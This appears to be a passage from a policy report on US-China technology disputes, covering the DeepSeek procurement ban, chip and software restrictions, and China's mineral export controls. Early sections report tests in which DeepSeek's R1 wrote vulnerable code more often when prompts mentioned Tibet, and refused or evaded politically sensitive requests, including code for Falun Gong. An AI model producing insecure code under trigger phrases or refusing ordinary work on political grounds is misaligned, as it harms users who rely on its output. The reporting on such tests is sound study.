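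The comparison with American models was not quite like for like, because CAISI left the American developers' extra safeguards switched on and added none to the Chinese models. An agency that simply downloaded the Chinese models would run them that way, but it could add its own filters. Requiring a minimum score from every supplier, American or Chinese, would have dealt with hijacking more directly than banning one company.

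China could also object to CAISI as the tester, because its duties include assessing international competition in AI. When the 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they made clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The same release compared prices and counted downloads. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Commerce Department mixes product safety with industrial rivalry. Even so, a twelvefold difference is hard to attribute to a biased choice of tests.

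*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike gave the raw R1 weights 50 programming tasks, made 121 versions of the instructions by adding phrases about who the code was for, and ran every combination five times. R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time with the Tibet phrase.

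This is an increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. It amounts to roughly 20 more flawed programs per 250 answers. The researchers had another language model grade the code, and checked its grades against a human's on only 85 answers, where it was 91% accurate. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. They guessed that training on the Communist Party's values had taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association affected the code it wrote. Few civilian agencies would trigger the effect, though the State Department might.

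Political censorship is the best documented of the models' defects. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the models from outside China. The gap narrowed on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the refusals have more to do with politics than with ability. Pan and Xu caution, however, that their design cannot prove that Chinese regulation is the cause. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports that in an earlier CAISI test of 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as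 the American ones.

Some of this censorship takes place on DeepSeek's servers, where it would not affect a local copy. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent R1 prompts on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. Twelve got an error message or a blank reply. On another 72, R1 reasoned about the topic and then gave an answer that avoided it. They used DeepSeek's online service, so they could not fully separate the model's behavior from the company's filters. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights without those filters, and R1 still refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the code in detail.

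A censored model would be a poor tool for an analyst summarising Chinese politics, but the censorship hardly matters to an agency that uses the model to sort maintenance requests. Bot Mutiny does not mention censorship among the risks DHS gave for the order.

### American products built on DeepSeek

Beijing can attack the order most easily for covering third-party products, because an American vendor can build and sell such a product without sending DeepSeek data or money.

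CrowdStrike's results give DHS a partial defence. CrowdStrike tested both the full R1 and a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers. The smaller model's biases were often even more extreme. A product can therefore pick up R1's faults without containing any of R1's original weights. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that censorship can pass into other companies' products without users knowing.

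But retraining can also remove faults. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained or edited R1 so that it answered questions it used to refuse, while keeping most of its ability. It concludes that R1's censorship is neither a separate layer over the model nor a permanent part of it. A vendor might have fixed the refusals but done nothing about hijacking, and a buyer would have to test the product to find out. The public evidence is a good reason to require vendors to disclose and test their use of DeepSeek, but a much weaker reason to remove every such product, including those that pass.

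### Distillation, trade secrets and chips

The order came amid several other American measures against Chinese AI, and Beijing treats them all as one campaign. Its case is strongest when American officials themselves describe the danger as a loss of technological leadership.

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models through distillation, according to written testimony by Mahmood. Developers open fraudulent accounts, ask an American model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic made similar accusations that month. Both companies compete with DeepSeek and would gain from a crackdown.

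The US government made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning from White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The State Department cabled its diplomats to ask them to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

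CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that, in the joint advisory of 8 September, the agencies alleged that DeepSeek drew training data from four versions of Anthropic's Claude, five of OpenAI's ChatGPT, two of Google's Gemini, and Grok 4. They said distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but did not accuse it of ordering it.

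CyberScoop also points out that American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's copyrighted work, and that developers often distil models for legitimate purposes. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is common and objected to its scale and malice. Their clearest complaint about the methods is that the Chinese companies broke the American companies' terms of use. They also said the practice was "threatening U.S. technological leadership", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That is a complaint about competition, even if a fair one. Kratsios also made a safety argument, that distillation can strip out an American model's guardrails.

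None of this proves much about the DeepSeek order, because DHS did not base it on distillation. The order and the advisory are still partly connected, since CISA helped write the advisory and also decides on agencies' requests to keep DeepSeek products.

The sanctions of 19 October are better supported, because they began with a criminal trial. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, Ding also founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and told investors that the new company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying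 Google's technology. The State Department imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, which requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets.

Only one of the five targets, Zhisuan, was Ding's company. The others were the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a company owned by one of the funds. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. Americans may no longer make significant investments in any of the five and have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain dealings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). MiraclePlus backs many young Chinese technology companies, so the measure could also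 hurt founders who had nothing to do with Ding. Tang's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious", although a jury had found Ding guilty of the theft.

The remote-access rule of 16 November fits the word "containment" best. American controls already kept the most advanced AI chips out of China, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country and use them over the internet. The new rule restricts this, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models. It does not protect American users' data or American companies' secrets.

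The US government would argue that slowing China's progress in AI is a security aim, because a powerful model can help an army or a hacker. On that argument, security and containment do not conflict, since the rule is meant to make the United States safer by slowing that progress. The DeepSeek order is poorly suited to that purpose because it takes no computing power from DeepSeek, which can go on training models and giving them away, including to American businesses.

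### The blacklisting that did not happen

Washington also held back from the much harsher step of adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to its export blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to companies on that list. Unlike the DHS order, a listing could have cut DeepSeek off from American chips, software and equipment. The decision not to list the company suggests that Washington was not trying to cripple it.

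The restraint may have had more to do with the trade truce than with any view of DeepSeek, since more than 100 new listings could have put the truce at risk. If that was the reason, the decision is weak evidence of how dangerous American officials think these companies are. It might also help Beijing's case, because if a government delays security measures to protect trade talks, others may suspect that it could also speed them up to gain an advantage.

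The chip rule reduced the value of this restraint less than a month after the order became public, because it limits what Chinese AI developers can rent abroad whether or not Washington has blacklisted them. Still, the missing listings are evidence against the ministry's broadest claim, since they show that Washington was willing to leave some of its strongest measures unused.

### China's own restrictions

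The charge of discrimination is awkward for Beijing to make. As Pan and Xu note, China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, almost two years before DeepSeek became well known abroad. That block applies to the whole public, while the American order leaves private citizens and businesses free to use DeepSeek. Chinese rules also require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public an AI service that could shape opinion. In other disputes, China has restricted American memory chips and security software on security grounds.

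China has used government purchasing in the same way. In June, four months before the ministry protested against an American purchasing ban, China restricted government procurement from designated U.S. companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Beijing can describe the June measures as retaliation, but not the ChatGPT block, which came before any American ban on DeepSeek.

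So the ministry is poorly placed to argue that a government must ignore a supplier's nationality when it buys technology for itself. But China's record does not justify the DeepSeek order. An American vendor with a well-tested product built on DeepSeek has the same grounds for complaint however Beijing treats ChatGPT.

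## Shutting American technology out of China: Micron, Nvidia and security software

China has barred or discouraged purchases of American technology several times since 2023, usually saying that the products endanger Chinese networks or data. Another such restriction would let Beijing answer the DeepSeek order almost in kind, but a ban on American chatbots would add little to the existing block on ChatGPT. So far Beijing has targeted memory chips, AI chips and security software.

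Beijing has not called any of these steps a countermeasure, whereas the Commerce Ministry openly presented its government purchasing ban of June 2026 as retaliation. Beijing publicly announced only the steps against Micron in 2023 and the summons to Nvidia in 2025. Officials told companies about the others privately, and the press reported them.

| Date | Measure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
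| 21 May 2023 | Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying Micron's products | Official announcement |
| 31 July 2025 | Regulator summons Nvidia over its H20 chip | Official announcement |
| August 2025 | Officials press companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips | Unnamed sources; Nvidia later told investors that Beijing had restricted its sales |
| Autumn 2025 | New state-funded data centres may use only Chinese AI chips | Unnamed sources |
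| January 2026 | Companies must replace American and Israeli security software | Unnamed sources, and a directive that journalists saw |
| 2026 | Officials hold back large imports of Nvidia's H200 chip | Unnamed sources; Nvidia told investors that Beijing had restricted its sales |

### The review of Micron

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, announced on 31 March 2023 that it was reviewing the products Micron Technology sells in China. Micron, an American company, was then the world's third-largest maker of memory chips, which hold data in phones, computers and servers. According to TechHQ's *China imposes chip sales restrictions against Micron*, no foreign chipmaker had faced a Chinese cybersecurity review before.

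These reviews exist to protect what Chinese law calls critical information infrastructure, the networks and systems that the state considers vital. The definition is broad enough to include telecoms, transport and finance, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Operators of such systems must apply for a review before they buy a product that could affect national security, and the authorities can also open one themselves. The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, conducts the reviews. In its notice on Micron, the CAC cited the National Security Law of 2015, the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the Cybersecurity Review Measures, revised in 2021, according to *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale.

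A supplier can do little in response to a review. The Measures require it to cooperate and hand over the material the office requests. It may complain that a reviewer was biased or leaked its information, but the Measures provide no way to appeal the result. American law gave DeepSeek more options, including an appeal to a court. Micron said during the review that it was cooperating fully. It may not have known what it had to answer, since the CAC's public notice revealed little, according to DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy.

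The CAC announced its finding on 21 May, 51 days after it opened the review. It said Micron's products had "serious network security risks" that threatened the supply chain of critical infrastructure, and it told the operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them. JURIST's *China bans US chip maker from critical infrastructure projects* (2023) notes that the CAC gave no details of the risks.

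Outsiders cannot test the charge without details. Memory chips do not connect to the internet by themselves, so it is hard to guess what the CAC had in mind. Micron also makes storage drives, which run their own software and can have flaws, but the CAC did not mention any such flaw. The US Commerce Department said the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). DHS also withheld some of its evidence on DeepSeek, but it did at least explain its concerns.

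### What the ban did to Micron's business

The published ban was fairly narrow. It applied only to operators of critical infrastructure, so a phone maker, for example, could keep buying from Micron. But companies outside the ban soon came under pressure too. In a filing of 16 June 2023, Micron told investors that infrastructure operators or government representatives were contacting several of its customers, including phone makers, about their future use of Micron products.

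Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of Micron's worldwide revenue at the time. Micron estimated that half of this revenue, a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide total, was at risk. The ban therefore threatened far more revenue than came from the one group of buyers it covered.

Micron's actual losses from the ban are harder to measure. Its revenue fell to $3.75 billion in the quarter to 1 June 2023, from $8.64 billion a year earlier, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2023). The ban covered only the last eleven days of that quarter, so most of the fall must have had other causes. Commenting on the results, Micron called the risk to its Chinese business a "significant headwind" that was slowing its recovery.

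Micron kept its factory and jobs in China even though Beijing had restricted the use of its products in the most sensitive parts of the economy. That summer the company still planned to spend about $600 million over several years on its assembly, packaging and testing operations in Xi'an, and to put up a new building there. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said this would help Micron meet more of its Chinese customers' demand.

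The ban has outlasted the dispute it was part of. In June 2026 PolicyRisk, a website that extracts regulatory risks from company filings, reported that the ban was still in force and had cut Micron's revenue from customers based in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese customers accounted for about a quarter of Micron's revenue before the ban. In 2025 all customers based outside the United States together accounted for only about a third, so the Chinese share has probably shrunk, though heavy American spending on memory for AI may explain part of the change.

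The ban is also not among the measures that China suspended under the trade truce. Officially, it is a security finding about one company's products. This makes it easier for Beijing to keep the ban while bargaining over other things, because trading away a security finding would cast doubt on it.

### Why Beijing chose Micron

The timing suggests that the review was retaliation. The CAC opened it less than six months after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. TechHQ called it China's most significant retaliation since Washington began trying to cut off Chinese access to high-end chips. Many Chinese internet users also saw the ban as retaliation. Asia Times (2023) quotes one who warned companies against eating Chinese food while trying to smash the Chinese pot.

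However, Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* gave the official line, citing experts who called the ban an individual case and said it did not show China was targeting any country. Security regulators do have to judge products one at a time, as DHS did with DeepSeek, but the CAC disclosed nothing that would explain why Micron's memory was more dangerous than other companies'.

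Self-reliance would not explain the choice either. If Beijing had mainly wanted to make room for Chinese memory chips, it would have had good reason to restrict Micron's larger South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK Hynix, too. Barring only Micron hurt an American supplier while Chinese buyers could turn to the Korean ones, although Chinese memory makers may also have gained some orders. Of the cases in the table, Micron still looks most like retaliation, though Beijing has never described it that way.

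### Nvidia's H20 chip

China had no such easy substitute for Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips developers use to train and run AI models. Nvidia made a weakened chip, the H20, for Chinese customers to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence even for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the Trump administration allowed sales to resume.

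About two weeks after that concession, on 31 July, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20. The concern was that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, CTV News reported. The regulator asked for supporting documents and cited the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty, and the CAC's statement did not ban purchases of the chip.

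The worry had a source in Washington, where Congressman Bill Foster had proposed a bill in May that would make Nvidia build tracking functions into its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025). The proposal could reasonably make Chinese buyers hesitate, but it was not evidence about chips already on sale, and the CAC published no sign that the H20 had such a function. DHS's warning about malware in DeepSeek's models likewise described a possible danger without showing that it was present.

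Bloomberg and the Financial Times both reported in August 2025 (as cited in Fortune, 2025) that officials had gone further in private and were pushing Chinese companies, particularly those with ties to the government, to stop buying Nvidia chips, though Beijing published no such instruction.

In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) confirmed to investors that Washington had granted licences for the H20 from August 2025 but that "such sales were restricted by the PRC government". This is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading its investors. The report does not specify whether officials issued a written order, made telephone calls or simply refused permits. VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls, puts H20 sales at only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025. It attributes the low sales partly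 to stronger competition in China, so official pressure may not account for the whole shortfall.

In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator also issued a preliminary finding against Nvidia.

### Chinese chips in state-funded data centres

By autumn 2025 Beijing had moved from pressure over one supplier to a ban on all foreign AI chips in part of the market. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, cites two people as saying that new data centre projects receiving any state money must use only Chinese-made AI chips. Regulators had ordered the owners of projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them.

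This is the closest Chinese parallel to the removal duty in the DeepSeek order. It is harsher in some respects, because it covers any project with state funding and makes owners remove expensive hardware. But it exempts projects that are further along from automatic removal, whereas DHS allowed no general exemption for products that agencies had already installed.

Beijing did not publish the guidance, so outsiders cannot read its exact terms. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the measure as in force with no end date. The entry is based on the press report of 5 November 2025 and has not changed since, so it does not independently confirm that officials still enforce the rule.

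China's pursuit of self-reliance explains the data-centre rule much better than retaliation does. The rule applies to all foreign chips, although it mainly hurts American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and it favours Chinese producers such as Huawei. It was reported six days after Trump and Xi met in Busan, when China was suspending much of its open retaliation. A new measure against American companies would have made little sense as retaliation at that point, but a long-term plan to build up Chinese chipmakers could continue regardless.

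### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

After Busan, Washington made a larger concession when Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the United States began to consider export applications case by case, and eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Beijing then held back many of the chips Washington had agreed to release.

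Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to the company's August filing. Less than 1% of that came from sales in China of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. Nvidia had also taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments. It described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from competing in China's market for data-centre computing, and said its absence was helping rivals attract customers and developers worldwide.

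Sales picked up for a while. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

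By that point about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Beijing had not approved large imports, but it had let in some chips, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries.

There is little reason to connect the halt to China's threat over DeepSeek, which came four weeks earlier. Beijing had been restricting the H200 since well before DHS published its order, and Nvidia sold more of its licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October than in the one before. The licensing terms may also have contributed to the halt. Each H200 has to go through the United States for inspection, which brings a 25% tariff, and Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of that cost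 on to its customers.

The Chinese limits applied to DeepSeek itself. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that officials had told DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, which means running a finished model, Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors.

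This division of labour looks like industrial policy. The H200 is most useful for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind, so Beijing allowed some foreign supply there and reserved the easier work for its own manufacturers. It did not ask companies to boycott Nvidia outright. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to the same report on the Hong Kong stockpile.

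The policy is expensive for Chinese developers. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing seems willing to accept that to build up a domestic supply, but it would be a costly way to punish the United States for banning an AI model, because the companies that need the chips are the ones the Commerce Ministry says it is defending.

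### Leverage built up during the truce

Beijing tightened its restrictions on Nvidia just after Washington had loosened its own, both in July 2025 and in early 2026. Retaliation in a trade fight usually follows a new restriction, so these moves are hard to call retaliation for a specific American act.

American policy was still part of the cause. Washington had blocked sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, tightened the rules in 2023, blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. A Chinese company that built its business on Nvidia's chips could lose its supply with the next rule. Beijing had wanted more domestically made chips for years before these restrictions, but each one strengthened the case for them, and later permission to buy American chips did not reverse that.

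Some analysts think the restrictions also serve as preparation for the next dispute. *Beijing Retaliates Against US Curbs; Forces AI Chip Swap, Bars US-Israel Software*, a summary by the Indian outlet Odisha Bytes of a Reuters analysis from spring 2026, cites analysts who thought China was using the truce to build up tools it could use against the United States. Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium China summed up the thinking as "if you want peace, prepare for war".

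The argument fits some of the tools better than others. New powers to punish companies that move their supply chains out of China give Beijing something to threaten with. The same article also mentions a demand that Chinese chipmakers buy at least half of their equipment for new capacity domestically, which mainly protects China against American threats. The chip restrictions serve both purposes to some extent. Beijing could offer Nvidia better access as a reward in later talks, but the offer will be worth less to both sides as Chinese buyers get used to other suppliers.

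### Foreign security software

In January 2026 China extended the same approach to software. Reuters' *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) cites two people who said Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security products from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Broadcom's VMware, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Israel's Check Point. Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns* adds CrowdStrike, which had tested DeepSeek's R1 for insecure code the year before. Neither report links the ban to those tests.

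The best evidence for the instruction comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters saw a government directive. According to their story, carried by The Edge Singapore, organisations had to check whether they used products from the designated companies and replace them with Chinese ones by the first half of 2026. US federal agencies have much the same task with DeepSeek, but the Chinese directive could affect many more organisations because, according to the reports, it went to companies. Reuters could not establish how many companies had received it.

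Chinese officials were reportedly worried that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. The concern is reasonable in principle, because security software needs deep access to the machines it protects, and many products send data about suspicious files back to their makers. American officials took a similar view of Kaspersky's antivirus products in 2017. DHS now makes a similar argument about DeepSeek's servers, and neither government can credibly call the other's argument a mere pretext if it is serious about its own.

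The affected companies had a good deal of business in China. Broadcom has six offices there and Fortinet three, according to Chinascope's *Beijing Orders Domestic Chinese Companies Stop Using U.S. and Israeli Cybersecurity Software*, which summarises a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. But a supplier cannot easily contest an order that the government has not published. It may not know which customers received the order, what exceptions exist or whether the order caused it to lose a contract. Without a published order, it is also difficult to tell how many Chinese companies had replaced the software by the mid-2026 deadline, or how strictly officials have enforced the order since.

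Officials could respond to the DeepSeek ban in the same secretive way, telling Chinese companies to drop another American product without mentioning DeepSeek. Foreign journalists might hear of it weeks later or not at all. But a hidden countermeasure would be a poor way to pressure Washington, because the American government would not know how to get it lifted. If Beijing wanted to make a point about the DeepSeek order, it would have good reason to announce its reply.

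The software ban was probably not a response to the American chip rule of 13 January, although an SC Media timeline presents it as Beijing's reaction "days later". Reuters reported early on 14 January that the notice had gone out in recent days, so Chinese officials had probably issued it before the rule or at about the same time. The rule also relaxed controls by opening the way for H200 sales, so Beijing had no obvious reason to retaliate against it.

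A general drive for self-reliance is a more convincing explanation. Reuters, in a report carried by The Times of Israel as *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, pointed to Beijing's wish to replace Western technology with domestic alternatives. But a rule meant only to help Chinese software makers would have covered suppliers from every country, and the reports name only American and Israeli ones. Israel was not part of the dispute over chips, although its security industry has close ties to its intelligence services. Beijing may have picked the suppliers whose governments it trusted least with Chinese data.

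## Export controls on minerals, 2023 to 2026

American companies lost customers because of the restrictions on Micron and Nvidia. China's export controls on minerals can do more damage, because they can leave a factory without a material it cannot buy elsewhere. *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (Teer, 2026) lists controls imposed since 2023 on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials. The four most important rounds each followed an American move against Chinese trade or technology.

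### Four rounds of controls

On 3 July 2023, China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration announced that from 1 August exporters would need a licence to ship gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China nine months earlier. *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes the licences as an apparent response to chip controls by the United States and its allies. The official aim was to protect national security, according to the International Energy Agency's database entry *Announcement on the Implementation of Export Control*.

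The ministry responded faster in the second round, issuing its notice on 3 December 2024, a day after the United States announced more controls and sanctions to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (CSET translation, 2024) prohibited all exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. It also ended, "in principle", exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony (a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants) and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. It still allowed graphite exports to the United States, but only after stricter checks. The ministry threatened legal action against anyone, in any country, who passed Chinese supplies of these goods on to an American buyer.

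Caixin Global (2025) notes that this was the first restriction on critical minerals that China had openly aimed at the United States. It took effect the same day, whereas earlier controls had given companies about a month to prepare.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covers the metals, their alloys and oxides, and some finished magnets, and it applies to buyers in every country. CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025) reports that the ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. Rare earths are metallic elements that are fairly common in the ground but difficult and dirty to separate. A few of the heavier ones keep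 magnets from losing their magnetism when hot, so makers of electric cars, wind turbines, fighter jets and guided weapons depend on them.

China announced its widest round of controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States extended its export blacklists to subsidiaries. It added restrictions on lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, and claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make outside China with Chinese rare earths. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes this as the first time China had used its export controls to regulate trade between two other countries.

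After the first round, China took between one and ten days to reply. Officials could hardly have drafted a ban on several materials overnight, so the ministry probably had at least some of these measures ready and was waiting for an occasion to use them. Such preparation is equally consistent with Beijing wanting the controls anyway and with it holding them for the next dispute.

### How a licence becomes pressure

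China rarely has to refuse anyone outright. Under the dual-use regulation in force since December 2024, the exporter in China must apply to the Commerce Ministry for a license. The foreign buyer cannot apply, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, even though the buyer's factory may run out of parts.

CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026) sets out the procedure. The exporter sends the ministry:

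- proof of identity for its managers
- the sales contract
- a technical description or test report for the goods
- documents certifying who will use them and for what
- anything else the ministry asks for.

The ministry then has 45 working days from the day it accepts the application to decide. Time spent consulting experts or inspecting the exporter or the end user does not count. If a case has a significant effect on national security or national interests, the ministry must send it to the State Council, and sometimes also to the Central Military Commission, and the deadline no longer applies. Customs will not release the goods without a licence.

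The ministry's deadline of 45 working days amounts to at least nine weeks. If an American motor plant had four weeks' supply of magnets and no other source when the ministry accepted its supplier's application, it would stop after four weeks and could stand idle for another five before the ministry missed its deadline. The ministry often takes longer than its published times, according to the Canadian service.

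Supply also depends on the type of licence. A single-item licence covers a single export of one product to one end user, so a supplier making monthly deliveries to a plant may need a new licence each time. A general licence allows repeated shipments for up to three years, but only exporters with an established compliance system and fairly stable customers can apply. The ministry can loosen or tighten supply by granting more of one type or the other, without changing any published rule.

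Beijing also learns a lot about foreign industry from licence applications. The ministry's *Export Licence for Dual-Use Items and Technologies Application Form* has boxes for the end user, quantity and unit price. Kim Daegwon, a South Korean customs broker, discussed the October 2025 rules in Asia Economy's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*. He expected Chinese officials to check manufacturers' bills of materials, which show who supplied each material and at what price. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a September 2026 briefing, argues that Beijing has used licensing to map its adversaries' defence industries. Companies that want magnets quickly have a strong incentive to answer the ministry's questions in full.

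Electronic components and products made by further processing the controlled magnets can be exported from China without a licence, according to Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls*. A foreign company that cannot get magnets may therefore be able to buy a finished component from a Chinese factory instead. This also suits China because it moves more of the work there.

### The 0.1% threshold in numbers

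The October 2025 rules would have taken licensing much further. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products made outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of a product's value. These products were certain magnets, the parts and modules that contain them, and sputtering targets, which chipmakers use to deposit thin films.

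A hypothetical Japanese company makes a neodymium magnet that sells for $10 and contains 40 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

| Product leaving Japan | Price | Value of Chinese dysprosium | Share of price | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The magnet | $10 | $0.40 | 4% | Yes |
| A motor with one magnet | $200 | $0.40 | 0.2% | Yes |
| A drive unit with one magnet | $1,000 | $0.40 | 0.04% | No |
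| A drive unit with three magnets | $1,000 | $1.20 | 0.12% | Yes |

A Japanese company would need Beijing's permission to ship any such part worth up to $400 from Japan to the United States if it contained 40 cents' worth of Chinese metal. The company would apply to China's Commerce Ministry, and the Chinese version of its documents would be authoritative. It would also have to declare to its customer what percentage of the product's value came from Chinese rare earths. The customer would then need its own licence to send the product on to a third country.

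Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control on rare earth minerals and more* explains that the rules also cover listed goods made with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making, and that no minimum value applies to these goods. A magnet factory in Europe that uses no Chinese metal could still need a licence because it uses Chinese equipment or know-how.

The ministry would refuse applications for military users "in principle". It would decide case by case on materials for making or developing advanced chips and on materials for AI research with potential military uses. Advanced chips were defined as logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with at least 256 layers. China was adopting methods that the United States had used against it. Mayer Brown (2025) compares the rules to the American controls on foreign goods that contain enough American material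 or depend on American technology.

It is hard to say how well China could have enforced these rules. Chinese officials cannot inspect every motor that leaves Japan. But a Japanese magnet maker that ignored the rules could have lost its supply of Chinese dysprosium, and few companies would have taken that risk for one American order. The truce suspended the part of the rules on foreign-made goods before it was due to start on 1 December 2025.

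### What happened to supplies and prices

*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* estimates that China mines roughly 60% of the world's rare earths, refines more than 90% and makes close to 90% of finished permanent magnets. The refining share matters most for export controls, because a mine in another country gives its owner little protection if the ore has to be processed in China.

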